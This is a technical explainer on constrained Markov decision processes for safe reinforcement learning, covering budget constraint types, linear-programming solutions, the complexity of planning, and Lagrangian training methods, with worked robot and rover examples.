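# Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Risk Functions and Split Q-Values for Resource Budgets

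## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second total, called the cost, within a limit. The cost might be energy, money, or the number of times a robot bumps into something. The model comes from operations research, the study of how to run warehouses, networks and similar systems efficiently. It has since become a common way to state a safety requirement in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trying actions and observing the results. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a limit on expected total cost among the field's most popular formulations.

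### States, actions and Q-values

Every CMDP is built on an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions for each state. For example, a delivery robot might start at a depot with one parcel. Its states are "at the depot" and "delivered", and its actions at the depot are to cross a toll bridge or try the back road.

Transition probabilities, written $P(s' \mid s,a)$, give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The robot always gets through by the bridge, but the back road floods, and half the time the robot has to turn round and is back at the depot an hour later. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the robot has the same chance of getting through on its fifth attempt as on its first.

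The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores each step. If a delivery earns 10 and ends the run, the bridge has a reward of 10 and the back road has an average reward of 5. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic, such as always taking the bridge, or randomised, such as tossing a coin every hour to decide.

Most models also discount the future. They multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ a delivery one hour late is worth 9, and two hours late 8.1. Besides expressing a preference for getting things done early, discounting keeps the total finite when a run has no fixed end. In an ordinary MDP the agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted total,

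$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

To compare single actions one needs a finer quantity. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future total after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a').$$

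In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever the agent does next. Suppose the robot plans to take the bridge at every later opportunity. Crossing now is worth 10. Trying the back road now earns 5 on average and leaves a one-half chance of being back at the depot, where the robot can still take the bridge. With a discount factor of 0.9, the back road is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 9.5$. This is less than 10, so switching does not help, and always taking the bridge is the best policy.

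In an ordinary MDP, a single deterministic policy is best from every starting state, and one can find it by dynamic programming, working through the Bellman equation state by state and picking the action with the highest Q-value each time. This may no longer hold when a budget is added.

### Adding a cost and a budget

A CMDP adds a second number to each step, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a limit $d$ on its total, which is the budget. The aim is now to find the policy with the highest expected reward $J_r(\pi)$ among those whose expected discounted cost $J_c(\pi)$ stays within the budget:

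$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets all the limits is feasible. Replacing $r$ with $c$ in the definition of a Q-value gives the expected future cost of an action.

For the robot, suppose the bridge costs one toll, the back road is free, and the budget is half a toll per run. Always taking the bridge costs 1, which is over budget, so that policy is infeasible. Never taking it costs 0 and earns about 9.09, but leaves the whole budget unspent. Because the definition constrains the expected cost, the limit applies to the average over many runs, and a single run may exceed it. Researchers also use stricter constraints that apply to every run or every step.

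A constrained MDP keeps cost separate from reward. A designer could instead subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP, but the right multiple is hard to choose. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard on a video-game-style navigation task. The agent had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They gave each requirement a penalty weight, tried seven values per weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination.

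With the marker requirement alone, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements together, 2 of 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid might have found one that worked, but each combination takes a full training run, and with seven weights per requirement, each new requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven.

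Even with a single cost, the range between too small and too large a penalty can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) found that on Ant-Circle, a simulated locomotion task, a penalty coefficient of 1 produced agents that incurred huge costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced agents that never learned to earn any reward. One can instead penalise only the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, but *CSPO* (2026) notes that if this penalty is smooth, its coefficient typically has to grow without bound for the solution to match that of the constrained problem.

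The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton takes an opposing view, the "reward hypothesis", which holds roughly that any goal amounts to maximising one expected sum of rewards. Roy and colleagues reply that even if this is true in principle, nothing guarantees that the right reward function is simple enough for a person to write down. That seems right, but a CMDP still requires someone to choose a number, the limit $d$ instead of the weight. Roy and colleagues concede that limits can be hard to guess too. In some earlier experiments, researchers first trained an unconstrained agent to find the normal range of costs. Choosing a limit instead of a weight is worthwhile when the limit has natural units, like a percentage of time or the capacity of a battery.

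### Solving a known CMDP with a linear programme

Linear programming can solve a CMDP exactly when the states and actions are finite and all the transition probabilities are known. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of those variables. Standard software solves these problems reliably.

The key step is a change of variables. Instead of searching over policies directly, one searches over occupancy measures. The occupancy $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ during a run:

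$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Total reward is then just each occupancy times its reward, added up, and total cost works the same way. Both are linear in $x$, although neither is linear in the policy. Writing $\mu(s)$ for the probability that a run starts in state $s$, the programme is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0} \quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) && \text{(objective)}\\
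\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s' && \text{(flow)}\\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d && \text{(cost)}
\end{aligned}$$

The flow constraints require the agent to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there, with arrivals discounted by one step. Without them, the programme could assign rewarding actions more occupancy than any policy could achieve. The constraints ensure that every solution corresponds to a policy, whose probability of choosing an action in a state is that action's share of the state's total occupancy: $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

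The delivery robot's problem has only two relevant unknowns, the occupancy $u$ of the bridge and $v$ of the back road. The flow constraint at the depot is $u + v = 1 + 0.45v$, because each run starts there once and each back-road attempt leads back with probability one half, discounted by 0.9. The objective is $10u + 5v$ and the cost constraint is $u \le 0.5$. The best choice uses the whole budget, so $u = 0.5$, which forces $v \approx 0.91$ and gives a reward of about 9.55. The robot should therefore take the bridge with probability $0.5/1.41$, or about 35%, each time it is at the depot. This probability is below 50% because a robot that turns back from a flood chooses again, and any later bridge crossings also count against the budget.

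Tossing one fair coin before the run and then taking either the bridge or the back road throughout gives the same occupancies, and hence the same reward and cost. More generally, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) presents a proof that a policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce the occupancies of any policy, including one that uses memory. So the agent gains nothing from remembering its history, at least under an expected budget and a single discount factor. The guarantee fails if reward and cost have different discount factors.

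Many texts multiply occupancies by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1, like probabilities. The cost limit must then be scaled to $(1-\gamma)d$, but the linear programmes in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) and the lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) leave it at $d$. If $d$ is meant as a limit on the ordinary discounted total, using that version with $\gamma = 0.99$ makes the budget a hundred times too loose.

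### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The robot's optimal policy is randomized, and no deterministic policy within the budget does as well. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), which proposes a method for keeping a learning agent within budget, gives a smaller example. Its CMDP has no discounting and a cost limit of 0.5. At the start, the agent chooses between an action that leads to a cost of 1 and an action with a cost of 0. Always choosing the costly action breaks the limit, while always choosing the zero-cost action gives up reward. The best policy takes each with probability one half, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. Half of the runs cost 1 and half cost 0, so the policy meets the limit only on average.

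The geometry of the linear programme explains why this happens. Without the cost constraint, the possible occupancies form a many-sided solid whose corners are the deterministic policies, and a linear objective always attains its maximum at some corner. The cost constraint cuts through the solid and creates new corners partway along its edges. Each new corner is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of its edge. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that with $M$ constraints some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

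This example also shows why a blended reward can fail even with the perfect weight. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the robot's reward for each toll turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. If the penalty is below about 0.91, the best policy is always to take the bridge, and if it is above, the best policy is never to take it. At the threshold, both actions and every mixture of them are equally good, so the blended problem gives no reason to pick the 35% mixture over one that exceeds the budget. Szepesvári makes the general point that an MDP with one reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so solving it cannot by itself produce a policy that has to be random. Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty during training, have to deal with this problem.

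Under a budget, the best policy can also depend on where runs start. Szepesvári gives a two-state example with a main reward and a second reward whose average must not fall below zero. Only the first step counts. In the left-hand state, the agent can stay, which earns neither reward, or move right, which earns 1 unit of the main reward but loses 1 unit of the second. Runs that begin in the right-hand state earn 1 unit of each. If every run begins on the left, the agent must always stay. If three quarters begin on the left, it can move right up to a third of the time, because the runs that begin on the right offset the loss of the second reward. If half or fewer begin on the left, it can always move.

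So the right action in one state depends on what happens in states the agent may never visit in that run. But dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the present state, whatever has happened so far. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy of a constrained problem can violate this principle. An engineer may therefore have to solve the whole problem again when the starting conditions change. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, derive bounds on how much reward is at stake, which can help the engineer judge whether solving it again is worth the computation.

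Szepesvári acknowledges that a randomised policy is hard to defend in an application such as a self-driving car, where people will want to know why the system did what it did. But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently on all large problems.

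### From inventories to learning agents

MDPs date from the late 1940s and 1950s, when researchers used them for problems such as how much stock to order and when. Bellman's book on dynamic programming appeared in 1957 and Ronald Howard's on Markov processes in 1960. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a tutorial, traces the linear programme to several papers of 1960, one of them by Alan Manne. The linear programme's usefulness for constraints became prominent later. According to Feinberg and Shwartz's introduction to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, most research until the early 1980s concerned the Bellman equation and ways to solve it, and attention then shifted to problems that dynamic programming could not handle directly, including those with several criteria.

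Communication networks motivated much of the work on CMDPs. A network that carries voice, video and data must meet different standards for delay, lost packets and throughput for different traffic, as Eitan Altman describes in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*. A single overall score represents these requirements poorly. Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, brought the theory together. It covers a single controller that minimises one cost under limits on others, characterises the achievable occupancy measures and reduces the problem to a linear programme. Reinforcement-learning papers now cite it as the standard reference, and some credit Altman with introducing CMDPs. This overstates his role a little, since Feinberg and Shwartz also cite earlier books that cover constrained problems, including one by Lodewijk Kallenberg from 1983.

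The linear programme needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. At each step, the agent observes only the state it was in, the action it took, the reward and cost that followed, and the state it reached. It can estimate the probabilities from these observations and still build on the linear programme. Theoretical work such as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) and *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) starts from the occupancy formulation. But the programme has one variable for every state-action pair, which is far too many if the state is a camera image.

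The agent can instead learn Q-values directly, without a model. After each step, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the delivery robot already has the correct value of 10 for the bridge. It moves its estimate for the back road towards 10 each time it gets through, and towards $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ each time it meets a flood. Over many attempts, the estimate settles around 9.5, the value given by the Bellman equation, even though the robot was never given the chance of a flood. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. A second network can learn expected cost in the same way.

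The constraint makes this kind of learning harder than in an ordinary MDP because an agent that misjudges cost may exceed its budget without knowing it, whereas one that misjudges reward performs badly until it improves. Often the agent can learn what an action costs only by taking it and incurring that cost. A guarantee that holds once training has finished is therefore weak evidence of how much cost the agent incurs during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 methods that learn by interacting with an environment under an expected budget. Six have some theoretical safety guarantee, and only one of those guarantees covers the training period.

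## What can it mean to stay within a budget?

A delivery robot that averages half a toll per run meets its expected budget, even though some runs cost a whole toll. An average limit is fine for a toll account that a company settles once a month, but it is less suitable for a battery, because the robot cannot finish today's trip on charge it saved yesterday. Researchers therefore use several definitions of staying within a budget. The choice affects how much reward the agent can earn, what it has to remember and how hard it is to find a good policy.

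### The rover example

A rover has 4 battery units to complete a two-stage trip. In each stage, it drives either slowly or fast. Driving slowly earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit. Driving fast earns a reward of 3 and uses either 1 or 3 units with equal probability, depending on the ground. The rover carries an emergency reserve, so it can always finish the trip, but any use of the reserve counts as exceeding the budget.

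Let $C$ be the total number of units the rover uses in a run, and let $d = 4$ be the budget. If the rover always drives fast, it earns 6. It uses 2 units in a quarter of runs, 4 in half of them and 6 in the remaining quarter.

Costs are not discounted here, since a unit of charge drains the battery just as much late in the trip as early. Many papers do discount costs, including *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026). With a discount factor of 0.99, a unit used at step 100 counts as only about 0.37, so a limit on the discounted total is a poor model of a battery.

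### Five kinds of limit

**Expected cost.** The constraint from the basic CMDP is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

Driving fast uses 2 units on average, so a rover that always drives fast averages exactly 4 and meets the limit. It earns 6, the maximum possible. But it overspends in 25% of runs, whenever both stages are expensive.

**Chance constraint.** This limits the probability of overspending to some small $\delta$:

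$$\Pr(C > d) \le \delta.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 10%. The rover should drive fast in the first stage and then check its battery. If it has 3 units left, it can safely drive fast again. If it has only 1 left, it should drive fast with probability 40% and slow otherwise. It then exceeds its budget only if the first stage leaves it with 1 unit, it drives fast again, and the second stage uses more than that unit. The probability of this is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 10\%$. The expected reward is $3 + 0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1) = 5.4$.

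**Conditional value-at-risk.** A chance constraint ignores the size of the overspend, so a run that used 600 units would count the same as one that used 6. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. The constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{t}\Big\{\, t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

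The best $t$ is the cost at which the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average excess over $t$ within that share. For a rover that always drives fast, the worst half of runs contains equal numbers of 4-unit and 6-unit runs, which average 5. With $t = 4$, the expected excess is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, so the formula also gives $4 + 0.5/0.5 = 5$.

If the worst 10% of runs may use at most 4 units on average, the rover's best reward is 5. It cannot have any 6-unit runs, because 4-unit runs are so common that they would fill the rest of the worst 10%, and the average would exceed 4. If the limit on that average were 5, the rover could use 6 units in 5% of runs and earn a reward of 5.2.

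If the worst 10% of a policy's runs average no more than $d$, then at most 10% of its runs exceed $d$. Engineers therefore use a CVaR constraint as a cautious substitute for a chance constraint. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026), a paper on controllers that replan as they go, makes this substitution because chance constraints are NP-hard in general and the CVaR version is tractable. In the rover's case, the extra caution lowers the reward by 0.4.

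**Almost-sure constraint.** This is a hard budget, which every run must meet (apart from events of probability zero):

$$\Pr(C \le d) = 1.$$

The rover can still drive fast in the first stage, then fast again if it has 3 units left and slow if it has 1. Its expected reward is $3 + 0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5$. A rover that could not read its battery would have to fix its plan in advance. It could drive fast in only one stage, since two fast stages might use 6 units, so its best reward would be 4.

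**Anytime constraint.** Here the running total has to stay within the budget at every step $t$, as well as at the end:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t} c_k \le d \ \text{ for every } t\Big) = 1.$$

If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so the anytime constraint is the same as the almost-sure constraint. The two differ when the agent can recover some of the resource. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024), the first formal study of these constraints, gives the example of a car whose budget is its tank capacity and for which refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose a charger at the end of the rover's trip restores 2 units. A rover that always drives fast would then finish with a net total of at most 4, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint. It can still violate the anytime constraint, because it might have used 6 units before it reached the charger.

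Wachi and colleagues list limits on the cost of each step as a separate type of constraint. They suit rules such as a speed limit. A limit of 3 units per stage would let the rover always drive fast and use 6 units in total.

| Limit for the rover | Best reward if it can read its battery | Best reward if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 4 units | 6 | 6 |
| At most 10% of runs above 4 units | 5.4 | 4.8 |
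| Worst 10% of runs average at most 4 units | 5 | 4 |
| No run above 4 units (almost-sure or anytime) | 5 | 4 |

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* that expected, CVaR and hard limits are special cases of a single formula. The formula ranks the runs by cost and takes a weighted average of their costs, with weights that depend on rank. Equal weights on all runs give the expected cost, equal weights on only the worst share of runs give CVaR, and all the weight on the worst run gives a hard limit. A designer can therefore move gradually from an expected budget to a hard one by shrinking the share of runs that counts.

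### How much an average can hide

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) measured how far individual runs stray from an average limit. They used CarGoal1, a Safety Gymnasium benchmark task in which a simulated car earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost for entering hazardous areas. The benchmark's limit is an average cost of 25 per run.

They trained two versions of the same agent. One had a budget of 25 on its expected cost. The other had a limit on its average overspend, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C - 25, 0)]$. A run with a cost of 35 counts as 10 and any run below 25 counts as zero, so runs under budget cannot offset runs over it. Requiring the average overspend to be zero would amount to an almost-sure constraint, but they allowed a small tolerance, partly because a limit of zero may be impossible to satisfy strictly. They trained each version five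 times and tested each trained agent on 1,000 runs.

The agent with the expected budget averaged 24.4, just within its limit of 25, but exceeded that limit in 36.4% of runs. Those runs averaged 46.0, and some exceeded twice the budget. The agent with the overspend limit exceeded 25 in 9.4% of runs, which averaged 31.4. Multiplying each frequency by the average excess gives a mean overspend of about 7.6 per run for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. The second agent's reward was only slightly lower, at 33.3 compared with 34.0.

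That comparison somewhat understates the reward lost under the stricter limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained both agents on a range of budgets, so that one agent could serve several limits without retraining. They also trained a more conventional agent for a budget of 25 alone, with an expected budget and no information about its past spending. This agent earned 36.7, and the agent with the overspend limit earned about 9% less. A version of the overspend-limit agent trained only for a budget of 25 overspent in 0.7% of runs but earned 30.1, about 18% less than the conventional agent.

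The conventional agent's average cost was 19.2, well below the limit, but it still overspent in 29.2% of runs. So average cost, even when it is well below the limit, is a poor guide to how often an agent will overspend.

### Why the agent needs to know what it has spent

Memory does not help under an expected budget, because the average cost depends only on occupancies, even though occupancies don't determine how the cost varies from run to run.

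The rover can drive fast half the time in three ways. It can toss a coin before the trip to choose which one of the two stages to drive fast, toss a coin to choose between driving fast in both stages or in neither, or toss a new coin at each stage. Each policy gives a one-half probability of driving fast in each stage, so all three have the same occupancies, an average reward of 4 and an average cost of 3. But the rover never overspends if it always drives fast in exactly one stage, whereas it overspends in 12.5% of runs if it drives fast in both stages or neither, and in 6.25% if it tosses a new coin at each stage. The linear programme for CMDPs uses only occupancies, so it cannot distinguish between these policies.

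The set of acceptable policies may also no longer be convex, so a blend of two acceptable policies may be unacceptable. "Fast, then slow" and "slow, then fast" both keep the rover within 4 units in every run. The policy halfway between them drives fast with probability one half in each stage, so it sometimes uses 6 units. Without convexity, many optimisation methods can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

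Knowing past spending tends to help more as the budget constraint becomes stricter. Yang and colleagues calculated this for a small ten-step problem in which an unconstrained agent earns 25 at a cost of 25. With a limit of 15, they compared policies that depend only on the state with policies that also use how high the spending so far ranks among possible runs. When the limit applied to the expected cost, both kinds earned 15.00. When it applied to the average cost of the worst half of runs, the policies that used past spending earned 14.40 and the others 12.07. For the worst tenth, the figures were 13.93 and 9.40.

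The loss can be much larger than this. McMahan and Zhu prove that under an anytime constraint, a policy that ignores past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose the rover's first stage uses either no charge or the whole battery, with equal probability. In the second stage, the rover can spend a full battery on an observation worth 1,000 or earn nothing. A rover that cannot read its battery must always skip the observation, because it might overspend. One that can read it takes the observation whenever the battery is still full, and earns 500 on average.

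McMahan and Zhu show that the agent does not need its full history, only the current state, the time step and the total spent so far. Algorithms that add the remaining budget to the state give the agent the same information in another form. With this information, the best policy can also be deterministic, unlike under an expected budget. If every action the agent might choose at random is safe, it can take the most rewarding one. Under a chance constraint, the agent may still need to randomise. With a 10% limit, the rover's best deterministic policy earns 5, compared with 5.4 for the policy that sometimes gambles.

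### Which problems can a computer solve efficiently?

For an expected budget, linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under an anytime constraint, McMahan and Zhu show that the problem is NP-hard even when nothing is random. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step the agent is offered an item to take or leave. Taking it earns its value as reward and adds its weight to the cost, so the best policy is also the best way to pack the bag. With two anytime constraints, even finding a policy that obeys both is NP-hard, whatever reward it earns.

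Much of the difficulty comes from how many different totals the agent might have spent. After one fast stage the rover has used either 1 unit or 3, so the planner has only two cases to consider. If all costs are whole numbers of modest size, the number of cases stays manageable and exact planning takes polynomial time. With arbitrary decimals, the number of possible totals can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu tested their exact method on knapsack problems with random values and weights, and 15 steps already took about a minute.

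They therefore also propose an approximation that rounds costs down to a coarse grid, so that many totals merge into one. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget, but because rounding understates its spending, it may exceed the budget by at most a small amount that the designer chooses in advance. With an allowance of 10%, the method solved problems of 100 steps in about 2 seconds. It is guaranteed to run in polynomial time only if no single step can cost vastly more than the budget. This condition is mild for a car, which cannot burn more fuel on one road than its tank holds.

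A designer who cannot accept any overspending can run the same method with a slightly smaller budget, so that any excess stays within the true limit. But under a hard budget, even a tiny cut can greatly reduce the reward. With 3.99 units instead of 4, the rover can never risk driving fast, since a fast stage with high resource use and a slow stage together use 4 units. Its best reward drops from 5 to 2. The same cut to an expected budget would lower its best reward by only 0.02.

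McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, avoids this problem by rounding rewards instead of costs. The algorithm finds the lowest-cost policy that reaches each of a series of reward targets, then picks the highest target whose policy stays within the budget. Any rounding error slightly reduces the reward but doesn't make the policy exceed the budget. The method works for deterministic policies with a single expected, almost-sure or anytime constraint. Researchers had known for nearly 25 years that finding an exact solution for deterministic policies under an expected budget was NP-hard, but not whether an efficient approximation existed.

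Chance constraints are harder because finding even one deterministic policy that satisfies a single chance constraint is NP-hard. McMahan's 2024 method, which never breaks the limit, therefore cannot extend to them. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, allows small violations instead. For a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, the algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best compliant one and exceeds $d + \epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta + \epsilon$. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints. For a rover with an emergency reserve, a 10.1% chance of overspending instead of 10% would rarely matter.

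The 2025 algorithm can also combine different kinds of limit. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, an expected limit on carbon dioxide and a chance constraint on wear and tear. An anytime limit suits fuel because running out strands the vehicle, while an expected limit suits emissions because they matter mainly in total. The number of limits has to stay fixed as the problem grows, because with many limits even finding an approximately compliant policy is NP-hard.

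McMahan's results do not cover CVaR, and ordinary dynamic programming fails for it too. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) describes a common remedy that uses the formula for CVaR as a minimum over $t$. Once $t$ is fixed, the expected excess over $t$ is an ordinary expected cost, as long as the state includes the amount spent so far. A planner can solve this simpler problem for different values of $t$ to find the best one.

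A learning agent also needs enough data to estimate how often it will overspend. Lu and Yi show that this need not take many more samples than learning to earn reward. In their setting, the agent can try any action in any state as often as it likes, and each action has only a few possible outcomes. For a problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the number of samples required grows in proportion to

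$$|S|\,|A|\left(\frac{T^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{T}{\rho^2}\right), \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $T$ is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward, and $\rho$ is a safety margin: the method competes with policies whose probability of overspending is at least $\rho$ below the limit. The first term has the same form as for an ordinary MDP, and the second is the price of checking the chance constraint. Lu and Yi also prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better. But they assume that the agent has a planner able to find the best policy from the data, and they do not claim that such a planner would run in polynomial time.

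## Why do Lagrangian methods overspend?

Learning agents often exceed an expected budget, even though it is the easiest kind of limit to plan for. The usual way to train them is a Lagrangian method, which penalizes the agent for each unit of cost and adjusts the penalty until the average cost meets the limit. The agent can overspend for a long time during this adjustment, and in some problems the penalty never settles.

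### A price for each unit of cost

The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative. The Lagrangian uses it to combine reward and overspending in a single number:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training changes the policy to raise the Lagrangian and changes $\lambda$ to lower it. When a policy is over budget, $J_c(\pi) - d$ is positive, so raising $\lambda$ can lower the Lagrangian without limit. When a policy is under budget, the Lagrangian is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where only the reward remains. The policy with the highest Lagrangian under the worst possible $\lambda$ is therefore the one with the highest reward within the budget.

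For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises the expected total of $r - \lambda c$. This is the blended reward that a designer would otherwise weight by hand, but here the training process chooses the weight. After each round it applies the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent overspends and falls while it underspends.

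Suppose the rover has an expected budget of 3 units and is charged $\lambda$ per unit of battery. Driving slowly in a stage is then worth $1 - \lambda$, and driving fast is worth $3 - 2\lambda$ on average. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the rover should always drive fast, which uses 4 units on average and earns 6. If $\lambda$ is above 2, it should always drive slowly, which uses 2 units and earns 2. At exactly 2, all policies tie. So no value of $\lambda$ makes the best policy within the budget the only optimal one. That policy drives fast half the time, uses 3 units on average and earns 4.

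Suppose the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 for each unit of overspending. The rover drives fast for seven rounds, overspending by 1 unit on average, until the multiplier reaches 2.1. It then drives slowly for one round, which lowers the multiplier to 1.8, so it drives fast again. From then on it alternates between using 4 units and 2. A smaller step keeps the multiplier closer to 2, but the rover still drives either fast or slowly in each round.

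Saving the policies from many rounds and picking one at random before each run can give the right average. Kushwaha and colleagues mention such a mixture as the solution when several policies tie for the best Lagrangian. But half of the rover's runs would then follow a policy that is over budget on average.

### The training loop in a deep version

In a large problem, the agent cannot find the best policy for each price before the price changes. It improves a neural network a little, updates the price and repeats. A common version, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each round goes as follows:

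1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Update two critics, one for future reward and one for future cost.
3. Use the critics to estimate each action's reward advantage $A_r$ and cost advantage $A_c$, which are the extra reward and extra cost compared with the policy's average action in that state.
4. Adjust the policy network so that actions with a high $A_r - \lambda A_c$ become more likely.
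5. Compare the average cost of the recorded runs with $d$, and update $\lambda$.

In the experiments of *CSPO*, a 2026 paper that proposes a change to this loop, training lasts 10 million steps in rounds of 20,000, so the Lagrange multiplier changes 500 times. With PPO-Lagrangian, a high initial multiplier often led to overly cautious policies, and a low one could lead to long periods of overspending.

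### What zero duality gap guarantees

Lagrangian methods have a strong theoretical justification. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest Lagrangian any policy can achieve with multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. This is at least the best reward within the budget, because the penalty is zero or negative for any policy that meets the budget. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound. If the minimum equals the best reward within the budget, the duality gap is zero.

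For the rover, $D(\lambda)$ is the larger of $6 - \lambda$ (always fast) and $2 + \lambda$ (always slow). Its lowest value is 4, at $\lambda = 2$. The best reward within the budget is also 4, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for expected budgets in general if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap.

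The proof uses how the best achievable reward changes with the budget. For the best policies at any two budgets, there is a third policy with occupancies halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost are the averages of theirs. Each extra unit of budget therefore adds no more reward than the unit before it, which is enough to close the gap.

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) shows that the best Lagrange multiplier is the slope of this curve, the extra reward from one more unit of budget. Between budgets of 2 and 4 units, the rover's best reward rises by 2 per unit. A multiplier of 2 is therefore correct for a budget of 2.5, 3 or 3.5, so it cannot determine how often the rover should drive fast.

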